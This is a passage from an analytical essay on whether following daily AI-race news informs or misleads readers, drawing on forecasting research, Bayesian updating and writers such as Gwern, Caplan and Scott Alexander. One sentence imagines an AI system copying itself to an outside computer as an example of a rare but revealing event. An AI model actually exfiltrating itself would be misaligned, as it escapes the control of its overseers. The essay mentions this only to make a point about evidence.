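Public discussion seems to have had little to do with either mistake. Szilárd and his colleagues were alarmed because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the research institute RAND, relied on highly classified reports. The closest thing to race talk was the Soviet leader Khrushchev's boast that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". A competitor's boast like that is far more likely to frighten its rivals than a bystander's comment on a forum.

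In the missile case, better information corrected the mistake, and the essay's first lesson is to make sure you really are in a race. Both points support following the news. But publishing the truth also had risks. In October 1961 an American official gave a speech showing the Soviets that Washington knew how few missiles they had. The essay suggests that Khrushchev took this as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

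### What race talk has done in Washington

Much of the evidence about policymakers comes from lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies using competition with China to argue for military contracts, new data centres and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it is an open secret that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and included it in every proposal.

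The finished plan began with the statement that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks was in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is relevant to the first step of the worry because an American description of a race seems to have affected a debate in China. However, it is a single remark, reported second-hand.

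Officials don't always believe claims about a race. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that it was just a sales pitch. People have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Biden's officials cited it when they restricted sales of advanced chips to China, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that America would win by having the world, including China, run on its technology. Some people probably invoke the race to promote policies they already wanted.

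Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so the article isn't independent support for his 2018 warning. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for some of the institutes that, according to the article, helped shape Biden's approach.

People worried about catastrophic AI risk did a good deal to spread the race story themselves, which complicates the case for staying silent about it. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a group of allied countries build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read essay that the survival of the free world was at stake. If race talk has done harm, essays like these probably did much more than forum posts about new models.

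Interviews can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the events. A better test would give officials the same article about a Chinese model with and without the language of a race, and ask how much safety testing they would require of American companies.

### What a forum's silence could still change

By late 2026 it is too late to keep the idea of a race quiet. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed article from 2024, found that talk of a US–China AI arms race had become more prominent over five years despite warnings that it was polarising and bad for safety. The warnings may have slowed such talk a little, but they didn't stop it. Frontier developers watch each other's releases and don't need a forum to learn that the others are building. In terms of the 50% game, they already put q close to 100%, and keeping a few posts off LessWrong won't bring it below 20%.

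An agreement that each side could check might do that. Grace's own proposals are that the parties talk to each other, make commitments, watch whether the others keep them, and lobby for regulation. A community probably couldn't help with any of these without discussing who is building what. Talk of a race hasn't ruled out negotiation either. Transformer reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, and Axios reported that they agreed in September 2026 to hold them.

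If the people who fear a race stop talking about it, however, most of the remaining discussion will come from people who gain from one. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". The forums have some influence over how people in the industry think, because many people from the safety community have gone to work on AI capabilities, and some of them run AI companies. An argument that racing is against their own interests might change a few minds, but only if someone makes it where they will read it.

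The worry is at most a reason to be careful about posting. It doesn't count against utilistrutil's five minutes with Techmeme, because reading headlines in private doesn't make anyone hurry. Members can also share the facts without drawing a conclusion, for example by posting only that Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day after OpenAI's new models. Anyone who adds that OpenAI must now respond is making a claim about OpenAI's interests and should have to defend it.

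## Whether daily news misleads its readers

People who never post race news could still be making their own judgement worse by reading it. The argument that daily news does this has three premises:

- News reports what is unusual, so readers see an unrepresentative sample of the world.
- Over short intervals most changes are random, so people who check daily see more noise than trend.
- Readers don't correct for the selection or the noise.

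The argument fails if readers correct for how editors choose stories and how much the figures vary from day to day. They could then read every headline without being misled, though it would still take time.

### True stories about rare events

Gwern, an essayist who often writes about statistics and technology, makes the argument about selection in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*. Littlewood's law is a half-serious rule that an ordinary person should expect a miracle about once a month. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood counted an event as surprising if it had a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who notices one thing a second for eight hours a day notices a million things in about five weeks, so one of them should be a one-in-a-million event.

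The same calculation applies to whole populations. In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller considered a country of 250 million people, about the size of the United States at the time. If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, it happens to 250 people a day and more than 90,000 a year. Gwern extends this to a world of eight billion, where something with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening to a given person in a given month will happen about eight times a month. News organisations could therefore fill their pages with accurate reports of nothing but flukes.

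Selection bias in the news gets worse as the news covers more people. Ten stories about bad behaviour in a village of 100 people may give readers a fair idea of what the villagers are like. If the stories are drawn from a world of ten billion, they can all be about extreme, one-in-a-billion cases, and readers learn almost nothing about anyone else.

Gwern's main example is a series of threats against Jewish institutions in the United States after the 2016 election. Many people took them as a sign that Donald Trump had emboldened antisemites. A left-wing journalist turned out to have made some of the threats, and one man in Israel, who may have had a brain tumour, seems to have made the rest. Anyone who had suggested this explanation at the time would have sounded desperate. The correction got far less coverage than the original story.

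Stories about AI systems behaving badly have the same problem. Suppose people have a billion conversations a week with a chatbot, and one in ten million goes badly enough to shock a journalist. That makes 100 shocking conversations a week, and if the next version is ten times worse, there will be 1,000. A newspaper with room for two such stories will print two either way, though the ones it chooses the second time may be a little more extreme. Its readers can hardly tell the versions apart, but they could if they had a single published figure for the rate of bad conversations.

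Gwern concludes that readers may eventually have to ignore individual anecdotes. This is good advice for judging how often something happens, but a single case can still show that it is possible. In the Germanwings crash, a suicidal pilot used security measures meant to stop hijackers. The crash didn't show how many pilots are suicidal, but it did reveal a flaw in those measures. Similarly, one well-verified case of an AI system copying itself to an outside computer would show that this is possible, however unusual the circumstances. Evidence of what is possible matters more to people who worry about catastrophes than to most readers.

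Littlewood's law also applies much less to model releases, because there aren't billions of ordinary releases that go unreported. A weekly digest could mention all 44 in Amar Ujala's count. Most of the remaining selection comes from companies choosing which test results to publish.

Gwern proposes remedies, some of them playful, that would make coverage proportional to reality. A year with 50 fewer murders would get 50 headlines about the murders that didn't happen. A writer who gave one page to a person who said a treatment had cured their dandruff would have to give 100 pages to a study of 100 people in which it didn't work. A digest could apply a milder version to AI by listing every new model's scores on the same few tests, even when the scores are unremarkable.

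### Caplan and Wiblin on giving up the news

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that people would lose very little by reading less news. In *Bryan Caplan on why you should stop reading the news*, a podcast interview, he and the host, Rob Wiblin, discuss Rolf Dobelli's book *Stop Reading the News*. Caplan says the news hardly ever contains anything important to its readers personally, and that when it does, they will almost certainly hear about it some other way. For example, when he was driving his family from Washington to Florida during the George Floyd riots in 2020, friends he planned to visit emailed to tell him to stay away from Charleston.

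His friends could warn him only because someone had been paying attention, contrary to Caplan's advice, as davekasten had been when the H-1B rules changed.

Caplan recommends history books and Wikipedia to people who want to understand the world. By the time an event has a good Wikipedia article, the editors have usually removed the claims that turned out to be false or unimportant. He says he knows far more about Israel and Palestine from books than most Americans who follow the news do. This works well for an old conflict, but a researcher who needs to know what last month's models can do won't find that in a history book.

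Caplan also thinks the news distorts how people judge those in charge. Even a good government makes some mistakes, and if voters get angry about each one, politicians learn to avoid doing anything that could go wrong. For example, earthquake rules strict enough to prevent every building collapse would make housing enormously expensive, so the right number of collapses is above zero, but the press covers each one as a failure. A reader who follows incidents at AI companies needs a similar baseline, such as how many incidents a careful company would have. For accidents that could kill everyone, the acceptable number is much closer to zero than for collapsed buildings.

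Caplan's mildest claim is his most persuasive. He says it is "almost impossible to argue against" someone who cuts their news by 90% and remains almost as well informed. When Wiblin asked about people who mostly read good material, such as a weekly summary in The Economist, Caplan replied that this didn't sound crazy, so he has little objection to a weekly digest. His argument matters much less to someone who skims Techmeme for five minutes, because cutting that by 90% saves only four and a half minutes.

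Wiblin had been reading the news for one to three hours a day, about 10% of his waking life. After he and his wife heard Dobelli's arguments, they blocked the main news sites and feeds, and ten months later he was still reading about 90% less. He felt happier, more productive and less anxious. He read more books and listened to more lectures, although he spent about half of the saved time playing computer games with his wife, which he still considered a better use of the time than reading the news.

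This is one person's account of a change he already expected to help, and it concerns his mood more than the accuracy of his beliefs. Wiblin admitted that he sometimes missed the energy of following events live, which he compared to watching a sports match. He kept looking up specific technical news to prepare for his interviews, which is close to the exception Dahlgren makes for people who work full-time on AI safety.

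Caplan goes further in *Against Recent Events*, which treats the phrase "recent events show" as a sign of a demagogue. Someone with a fixed opinion can wait until events fit it and then cite them as proof. Caplan allows a few exceptions each century, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and the fall of the Berlin Wall. Otherwise he thinks serious people should judge by the whole of human history, and he promises never to claim that recent events have proved him right. He even says that the result of a single bet doesn't show much.

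How far this applies depends on how much relevant history there is. The last six months are about one ten-thousandth of the 5,000 years of written records, but one eighth of the four years since ChatGPT came out. Someone studying whether states keep their treaties can draw on thousands of years of cases, while there are very few cases that show how quickly chatbots improve, and most of them are recent.

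Caplan's experience with AI is a good counterexample. He had heard many excited claims about it that turned out to be false when he checked. In the interview he says that GPT-3 got a D on his labour economics midterm, which he took as further evidence that such claims were exaggerated. Three months later GPT-4 got an A. He was astonished, and decided that the person betting against him on AI had been essentially right, though the bet runs until 2030.

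He was right to change his mind because of one recent event. It was good evidence because he had been setting such exams for 25 years, knew what an A meant, and thought the model had seen few or none of his questions before. He had learned much less from years of other people's enthusiasm, and he needed the news only to learn that GPT-4 was out.

### Trend and noise over a day and a year

Noise is a separate problem from selection, and it would remain even if newspapers reported everything. Suppose some quantity changes each day by a fixed amount m, plus a random amount that averages zero and has a typical size s (its standard deviation). After two days, the fixed part has added up to 2m. The random amounts, r₁ and r₂, partly cancel out, since one may be positive and the other negative. To see how large their total usually is, square it:

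(r₁ + r₂)² = r₁² + r₂² + 2r₁r₂

If the two days are independent, r₁r₂ averages zero, because its positive and negative values balance. The average of r₁² is s², and so is the average of r₂², which makes the average square of the total 2s². The typical size of the total is therefore the square root of that, or about 1.4s, rather than 2s. The same reasoning for t days gives:

trend = m × t

random variation = s × √t

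trend ÷ random variation = (m ÷ s) × √t

Someone who waits 100 times as long sees a trend ten times as large compared with the noise.

Nassim Taleb illustrates this with a dentist who watches his investments at home and expects a return of 15% a year, with random variation of 10%. *Fooled By Randomness*, a blog post that shares its title with Taleb's book, works through the example. Over a year, the expected return is 1.5 times the typical random variation, so the chance of a gain is 93% if returns follow a bell curve. For a shorter period, the expected return is the annual figure divided by the number of such periods in a year, and the variation is the annual figure divided by the square root of that number.

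| Time between checks | Trend | Random variation | Chance of seeing a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 15% | 10% | 93% |
| Quarter | 3.75% | 5% | 77% |
| Month | 1.25% | 2.9% | 67% |
| Trading day | 0.06% | 0.63% | 54% |

If several dentists own the same investments, one who checks them daily sees losses on about 116 of the 252 trading days in a typical year. One who checks monthly sees four losses a year, and one who checks yearly sees a loss about once in 15 years.

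But the dentist who checks every day could add up all 252 changes and get the same total as one who checks once a year. Checking often harms him only if he treats each change as meaningful, for example by selling after three bad days. The argument about noise therefore depends heavily on how people react.

Whether daily news of the AI race misleads readers also depends on what they want to know. Suppose two equally good developers each release a new model every four months, two months apart from each other, and each model scores 6 points higher than the same developer's last one. The lead then changes hands six times a year, always by 3 points, although neither developer is gaining on the other. A reader who wants to know who is winning learns nothing from these six headlines, but a reader who wants to know how fast AI is improving can see the best score rise by 3 points with each release,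 or 18 points a year.

Real comparisons have errors as well, and Claude Fable 5.2's lead disappeared at the next lower setting. Suppose one developer gains 4 points a year on a rival it started level with, and the choice of tests and settings typically makes a comparison between them wrong by 4 points. After a month, the better developer has only a 53% chance of appearing ahead. The chance rises to 84% after a year and 98% after two years. Waiting helps even more here than with investments, because an error in one comparison doesn't carry over into the next.

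The calculation assumes many small, independent changes, like those in a share price, but some news is different. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic was a single decision with a deadline that Friday. Averaging it with a month of quieter days wouldn't have made it clearer, and the deadline would have passed by the end of the month.

### What people do with extra information

Experiments on investing are useful for testing whether readers correct for noise, because researchers can control what people read and measure what they do. In *Harmful Effects of Seemingly Helpful Information on Forecasts of Stock Earnings* (1994), people forecast companies' earnings using either basic information alone or basic information with more added. The added information made them more confident but less accurate, whether it was new or repeated what they already had. New information raised their confidence the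 most.

Critics of daily news fear something close to this, because people who feel better informed while their forecasts get worse have no reason to stop reading. Not all information can have this effect, since a forecaster who saw the final accounts early would do very well.

*Buy, sell, or hold?* (2017) describes a 1990 experiment in which the psychologist Paul Andreassen had people make 60 decisions about buying and selling a stock. One group saw only the stock's price and latest change. A second group also saw news that matched the price trend, good when the price was rising and bad when it was falling, and a third saw news that contradicted the trend. The number of shares people held followed the price less closely in the group that saw matching news than in the other two.

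News that seemed to explain the price movement therefore changed how people traded. This matters outside the laboratory because a journalist who has to explain a rise in a share price will naturally look for good news about the company. But the result doesn't show that the headlines made people trade badly, because whether it is wise to follow the price closely depends on whether price movements tend to continue or reverse.

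The 2017 study also ran a new experiment with 60 people, most of them students. Each saw 12 unlabelled graphs of share prices, with short news items appearing along the way. The researchers made the bad news by reversing good news, for example by turning a company's $115 million award in a patent case into an order to pay $115 million. In the eight graphs that counted, good and bad news appeared equally often with rising and falling prices, so the news did not help predict the trend, but people still relied on it more than on the graphs.

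Trusting the news was understandable, since in ordinary life a $115 million award is good for a company. The researchers suggest that people also like news because it gives them a story with causes, whereas a price graph looks random. The same may be true of AI news, where "Google overtakes OpenAI" is a better story than a chart of two lines that keep crossing.

Even an article's tone can affect its readers. Bosman and Kräussl had people read stock news written in either a positive or a negative tone. Those who read the positive versions expected higher returns and were more likely to buy. The effect on expected returns was strongest for stocks that had been doing badly.

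People can also react too little to news. *Buy, sell, or hold?* cites earlier research finding both overreaction and underreaction. In *Asset Market Reactions to News*, investors in an experimental market reacted too little to news about what an asset was worth. If people can make too much of an article's tone and too little of its facts, paying less attention to news won't fix both mistakes.

Expertise may not prevent these errors either. *Buy, sell, or hold?* notes that comparisons of the financial behaviour of ordinary people and experts have rarely found differences. This is some reason to doubt that AI specialists are immune, though they might do better when reading about their own field than investors do when guessing at prices.

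In *lc's shortform*, LessWrong member lc says that everyone they have seen discuss politics or current events on Twitter has sometimes spread obvious misinformation, however rational they used to be. But even careful users will sometimes do this. Someone who shares 3,000 posts a year and is right about 99.9% of them will still spread three false stories. The remark is therefore better evidence that Twitter is full of tempting falsehoods than that its users have lost their judgement.

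### The case for skimming headlines

On LessWrong, a researcher who disagreed with utilistrutil's advice wrote that the news mostly records which topics people are talking about and what they say about them. He thought the topics had little to do with what is important, and that what people say about them is overwhelmingly noise, even when it is true. He also said he follows MIT Technology Review because its predictions are surprisingly useful if you reverse them.

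If he was serious, that magazine isn't noise, because a reader who knows that a source is reliably wrong can learn as much from it as from one that is reliably right. Predictions are also commentary, not news. utilistrutil made a similar point in *All of utilistrutil's Comments + Replies*, replying that MIT Technology Review doesn't break much news and suggesting Techmeme instead. utilistrutil thought the critic had commentary in mind, and added that headlines are quick to skim and that a reader can ignore most topics.

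The critic and utilistrutil disagreed less than it seemed. The critic said he didn't need to hear about cuts at the AI Safety Institute a few weeks early, and that waiting for Zvi's newsletter was more than enough. utilistrutil answered that reading Zvi counted as following the advice. The remaining question was whether a researcher gains anything by hearing a story a few days before it reaches a digest.

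utilistrutil also defends journalists against the charge that they get everything wrong. Many experts have read a bad article about their own field and then wondered why they trust the same newspaper on other subjects. But an article can annoy experts because it is vague without being false, since most journalists write for a general audience on very short deadlines. According to utilistrutil, they hate having to publish corrections, so they check their sources and look for more than one when a claim is important.

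Reporters also differ greatly in how well they know their subjects. Someone who has covered cybersecurity for 30 years is likely to know more about it than someone who started last month, but most readers ignore bylines. utilistrutil suggests finding a few good reporters, avoiding a few bad ones, and reading only the headlines from everyone else. On this view, readers should hold news articles to a standard closer to that of a decent tweet than an academic paper.

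One piece of advice is to work out what a journalist's source probably said. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was getting smaller improvements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A later article said that some Google staff were seeking further gains by focusing more on hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, such as how much it changes after each batch of text. People on Twitter mocked the article because AI researchers have always adjusted these settings.

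utilistrutil asks what conversation could have produced that sentence. The reporter probably asked an engineer on Google's Gemini team what they were doing about the slowdown. The engineer probably said that they were going back over their hyperparameters to find improvements they had missed. Read this way, the article raises some good questions: which settings did they think would help, why had they missed them before, and were the other companies doing the same?

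The article would look the same if the engineer had been describing routine work and the reporter had mistaken it for a new response to the slowdown. It is therefore decent evidence that someone at Google discussed tuning with a reporter, but much weaker evidence that Google had found anything new. This way of reading the news also requires expertise, because a reader who didn't know that tuning was routine would have had no reason to be suspicious. Readers who enjoy reconstructing the conversation may also forget that their version is a guess.

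Another of utilistrutil's examples involves less guesswork. Scott Alexander had heard rumours of a plan to let OpenAI's nonprofit keep control of the company, but he couldn't find a credible source. The Financial Times then reported, citing people with direct knowledge of the discussions, that OpenAI's board was considering new ways to govern the company. The article also explained how extra voting power would keep the nonprofit in control, but gave no source for that part. utilistrutil infers that the reporter had a tip about the voting power that nobody would confirm, even anonymously. The voting power detail is therefore still a rumour, but a somewhat more credible one than Alexander had heard.

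### What specialists can correct for

Specialists have an advantage with news about their own subject. An AI researcher knows that companies choose which test results to publish and that small leads come and go, and is unlikely to mistake routine tuning for a breakthrough. But the same researcher may know no more than anyone else about Pentagon contracts or how the American government fires people. AI race news covers all of these subjects, so most specialists read much of it without expertise.

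Those readers can manage selection and noise if they know where daily news is unreliable. It is poor evidence of how often AI systems misbehave or which company is pulling ahead, but better evidence that a model exists or that a government has made a decision. Overconfidence is harder to manage. People in the earnings study felt more certain as their forecasts got worse, so readers cannot judge their accuracy by how well informed they feel. They would have to write down some forecasts and check them.

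The Axios article about the AI Safety Institute shows how daily news can mislead readers. One EA Forum commenter read it in February 2025 and became convinced that the institute was almost certain to close. Soon afterwards, knowledgeable people implied to him that the odds were still about even. He thought the news is biased towards suggesting that something is happening. Another commenter said that the White House had only possibly been planning to fire all the recent hires at the institute's parent agency, and hadn't decided how extensive the cuts would be. A month later, many of those hires had lost their jobs, but the institute still existed.

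utilistrutil accepted that headlines sound stronger than the articles beneath them, but thought that the effect was small and that people were clearly better off reading the story. That depends on how they read it. Suppose someone who had missed the news gave the institute a 10% chance of closing, and the informed view was 50%. They were 40 points out. A reader who believed the headline and went to 95% was 45 points out, slightly worse than knowing nothing. One who allowed for exaggeration and went to 70% was only 20 points out, and also knew that it was time to ask someone at the institute.

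## How far one news item should move a belief

Scott Alexander argues that a single event, even an enormous one, should usually change people's beliefs very little. Someone who has thought about a danger in advance already expects such events at some rate, so each one adds only a single data point. His main example is the debate over whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. He thinks the answer should make little difference to anyone's view of how dangerous virus research is.

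He supports this with a calculation. Suppose that before the pandemic you thought lab leaks were equally likely to be common or rare. The chance that one causes a pandemic in a given decade is 33% if leaks are common and 10% if they are rare. Your forecast for the next decade would be the average, about 21%.

Then a leak causes a pandemic. That was 3.3 times as likely if leaks are common, so the odds between the theories go from 1:1 to 3.3:1, and you now give a probability of about 77% to the theory that they are common. Your forecast for the following decade becomes:

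77% × 33% + 23% × 10% ≈ 28%

Alexander rounds a little differently and gets 27.5%. If the decade had passed without such a pandemic, your forecast would have fallen to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too, so he concludes that the origin of Covid hardly matters to the decision.

The same event moved your belief in the first theory by 27 points but your forecast by only about six. A scientist would have learned a lot from it about which theory was right, but it would have been little help to a government deciding how much to spend on laboratory safety.

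Alexander makes the same argument about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who had studied earlier terrorist attacks could have estimated that an enormous one would happen about once every 50 years, and decided in advance how much to spend on preventing it. When it came, they would have had little reason to change the amount. More than a hundred mass shootings are already on record, so the politics of the latest gunman adds almost nothing. Similarly, a reader who wants to know which company releases models fastest can ignore the 45th major model of 2026 and look at the whole list of releases once or twice a year.

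He also thinks that people who learn as much as they can from each disaster keep reversing their conclusions. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, many people told the movement to speak out early about a dishonest chief executive and to insist on strong company boards. A year later, OpenAI's board accused Sam Altman of being less than candid, dismissed him and lost the power struggle that followed. People drew nearly the opposite lessons from that.

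### Events that deserve a larger change

Alexander allows several exceptions, none of which requires anyone to change their forecast much. A hurricane in New Orleans calls for aid even if it teaches nobody anything about hurricanes. A dramatic event can remind people to look at data they have neglected for years, and it can help people who already agree to act together.

A single event should sometimes change a belief a great deal. It can expose a flaw in the model behind a forecast, for example if investigators found that a terrorist attack was the work of a secret society that had only just taken up terrorism. Some events are so improbable on a person's current views that even one should change those views substantially. A single case can also show how a thing works. If a spouse cheats at the first opportunity, it would be foolish to treat this as one data point among many.

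How far an event should move a forecast depends heavily on whether the person had considered it nearly impossible. Suppose the second theory in Alexander's example had given a leak pandemic a 0.1% chance per decade instead of 10%. The forecast would then have started at about 17%, and one such pandemic would have raised it to 33%. Bryan Caplan had a similar surprise when GPT-4 got an A on his exam, because he had been confident that it wouldn't.

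A careful reader who expected a government to threaten a frontier developer every few years should therefore have learned little from Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, but one whose plans assumed that governments would leave safeguards to the companies had a good reason to reconsider those plans.

Alexander's advice is easy to misuse because few people write down their expected rates beforehand. After an event, people can easily feel that they had always expected something like it, and use his argument as an excuse for learning nothing. The advice works best for people who can point to an earlier forecast.

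### Conservation of expected evidence

In the lab-leak example, without rounding, there is a 21.5% chance that a leak raises your forecast by 6.2 points and a 78.5% chance that a quiet decade lowers it by 1.7 points. The two possibilities balance, because each change multiplied by its chance comes to 1.3 points.

This balance follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, each weighted by its chance. In the earlier example of a flagship model, readers moved from 20% to 43% if a newspaper report appeared and to 11% if none did. A report appeared in 28% of cases, so the average is 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, which is still 20% because sorting the releases by whether they were reported doesn't change the overall share.

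A rational reader cannot expect the news, on average, to make them more worried, because anyone who expects that should already be more worried before reading it.

The rule still allows people to predict the direction of a change. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to see the result, will probably become slightly more confident. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising one point and a 1% chance of falling 99 points, so the expected change is again zero.

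### A limit on total movement

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much a belief should move over its whole life. Suppose a belief starts at probability p, changes by d₁, d₂ and so on as news arrives, and ends at 1 or 0 when the truth comes out. The changes add up to the difference between the final belief and p. Squaring both sides gives:

(final belief − p)² = d₁² + d₂² + … + 2d₁d₂ + 2d₁d₃ + …

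The terms that multiply two different changes average zero. Whatever the first change was, conservation of expected evidence requires the later ones to average zero, or the person would already have made them. That leaves:

average of (d₁² + d₂² + …) = average of (final belief − p)²

The final belief is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The average on the right is therefore:

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

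So the squared changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average, however the news arrives. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%.

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
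| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely and average 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

Because the changes are squared, one move of ten points counts as much as 100 moves of one point, so large swings use up the allowance quickly. A belief that starts at 30% has an average allowance of 0.21, and rising to 70% and falling back to 30% uses 0.32. A rational person will sometimes exceed the average, as the coin-tosser does when the first toss is heads, but someone who regularly makes swings like that is overreacting.

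### How often to change one's mind about doom

Many forum members state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* works out how often this number should change. If someone starts at 50% and always moves by one percentage point, the square of each change is 0.01², or 0.0001. These squares add up to 0.25 on average by the time the person reaches certainty, so getting there takes an average of 0.25 ÷ 0.0001 = 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is between four and five changes a week.

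Kwa expected fewer in practice, because much of the evidence comes in large pieces and most people don't start at 50%. Still, he thought an ideal market price for doom would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

One commenter noticed that their p(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks. A five-point step contributes 0.0025, so they should have expected about 100 such steps, or ten a year. They concluded that they were updating too much. Someone who replied agreed only in part, because the evidence about a new model is spread over many months. Its developer publishes test scores, then the public tries it, then people find ways to get more out of it, and safety researchers take longer still to study how it behaves.

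Lawrence Chan objected that the result depends on how evidence arrives. In his counter-model, doom has a 50% chance of happening, is equally likely in any week of the next ten years, and gives no warning. Each quiet week then lowers p(doom) by about a tenth of a percentage point. The only change of more than one point comes if the catastrophe happens, so the expected number of weeks with such a change is 0.5. The sum of the squared changes still averages 0.25, but nearly all of it comes from that one change.

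Another commenter thought the changes should come in bursts. Kwa replied that frequent small moves can coexist with rare large ones, as they do in the stock market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, often moves by 1% in a week but by 10% only a couple of times a decade.

After discussing it, Kwa and Chan agreed that under some reasonable models a belief changes by a point in most weeks, and under others it doesn't. They thought Chan's model almost never describes a sufficiently clever reasoner, who would find some of the evidence in advance. Kwa believed that AI is a topic suited to frequent small changes in belief. Chan was unsure whether most people should make them, but thought it plausible that people who learn a lot about AI in an average week should.

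They also advised against making one-point changes on purpose or fixating on individual news articles. They thought that considering the question itself works better. This advice is at least as consistent with reading a weekly digest as with reading the news daily. Someone who reads a week's news at once and moves by the net amount ends up with the same belief as someone who moved every day, provided both weighed the evidence correctly.

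### Whether real forecasters move too much

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used the limit to test whether people overreact. The test needs only a record of someone's probabilities, so a researcher doesn't have to know what the news was or what it meant. For a question that is still open, they compare the sum of the squared changes in probability so far with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p) and p is the person's current probability. For rational people the two are equal on average. If a belief keeps moving while uncertainty hardly falls, the person is probably overreacting.

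Across 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 geopolitical events, beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64% of the forecasters revised their forecasts too much. This seems to be a lasting trait, since people who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. Prices for more than 280,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

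In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) ran the same test on a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found that beliefs moved about five times as much as they should have. Professional-looking forecasts of world events are evidently much steadier than people's guesses about their own pay.

The test is much weaker when applied to one person. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational belief starting at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total above about 2.07, and they suspect that the true threshold is nearer 1.31. If the commenter whose p(doom) moved by five points did so once a fortnight for ten years, the total would be 0.65. That is well over twice the average but far below either threshold, so friends might suspect overreaction but couldn't prove it from the record alone.

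Stating probabilities carelessly can also look like overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that random errors in stated probabilities make even a rational agent fail the test. Each change contains the errors in both the old number and the new one, which adds twice the average squared error to the sum of squared changes. Even with no news, someone who states a fresh p(doom) every week with a typical error of five points adds about 0.26 in a year, more than the whole average allowance for a 50% belief.

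Augenblick and Rabin considered this explanation for their forecasters, but thought the typical error would have to be implausibly large to account for the excess, about 13 points when the true belief was 50%. Errors of that size seem much more plausible for people quoting a p(doom) in conversation.

### Weak news and strong news

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) argues that the strength of evidence explains much of why people overreact to some news and underreact to other news. People usually know whether a piece of news counts for or against a claim, but they are less sure how strong the evidence is. They therefore treat it as middling, so they overreact when it is weak and underreact when it is strong.

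In the first experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and estimated which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds. The researchers varied the mix of suits, so that a spade was sometimes strong evidence for the first deck and sometimes almost none. People reacted too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence, but they overreacted only when the likelihood ratio was below 1.5. They treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was, so a card that should move a belief from 50% to 52% would move it to about 54%.

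In the second experiment, 500 basketball fans predicted the winner of a game as the score changed. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when there was plenty of time for the lead to change, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Market prices showed the same pattern. Three months before an option on the S&P 500 expires, today's news is weak evidence of where the index will finish, but prices moved back and forth as though it were stronger. In the last two weeks before expiry, they moved by the right amount or too little.

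Most AI race news, such as one result on one test, bears only slightly on how AI will turn out over decades. Readers will probably make too much of an ordinary release and too little of the rare item that should change their minds. Hearing the same weak item several times could lead them to overrate it even more.

A reader can guard against both by estimating the likelihood ratio before revising a probability. For a test score, the reader would ask how often a developer would announce such a score if its progress were ordinary. If it would do so nine times in ten, the ratio can't be higher than 10/9, and a belief at 50% should rise to no more than 53%.

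### What the most accurate forecasters do

The best evidence on how good forecasters update comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 participants who had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions covered world events, such as whether a president would lose power by a given date, and half of them were open for 81 days or less.

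The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is twice the square of the gap between 100% and the probability someone gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

A forecaster with average habits scored 0.36. The expected score was 0.33 for someone who typically changed a forecast by ten points and 0.39 for someone who typically changed it by 31. How often people forecast mattered about as much, with an expected score of 0.33 for those who made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for those who made 1.1. To avoid confusing habits with luck, the researchers measured habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other.

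Small changes and frequent changes seem to help for different reasons. People who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters were no better at the start, but they sought out more information and their last forecasts were much more accurate. This is some of the best evidence for following the news.

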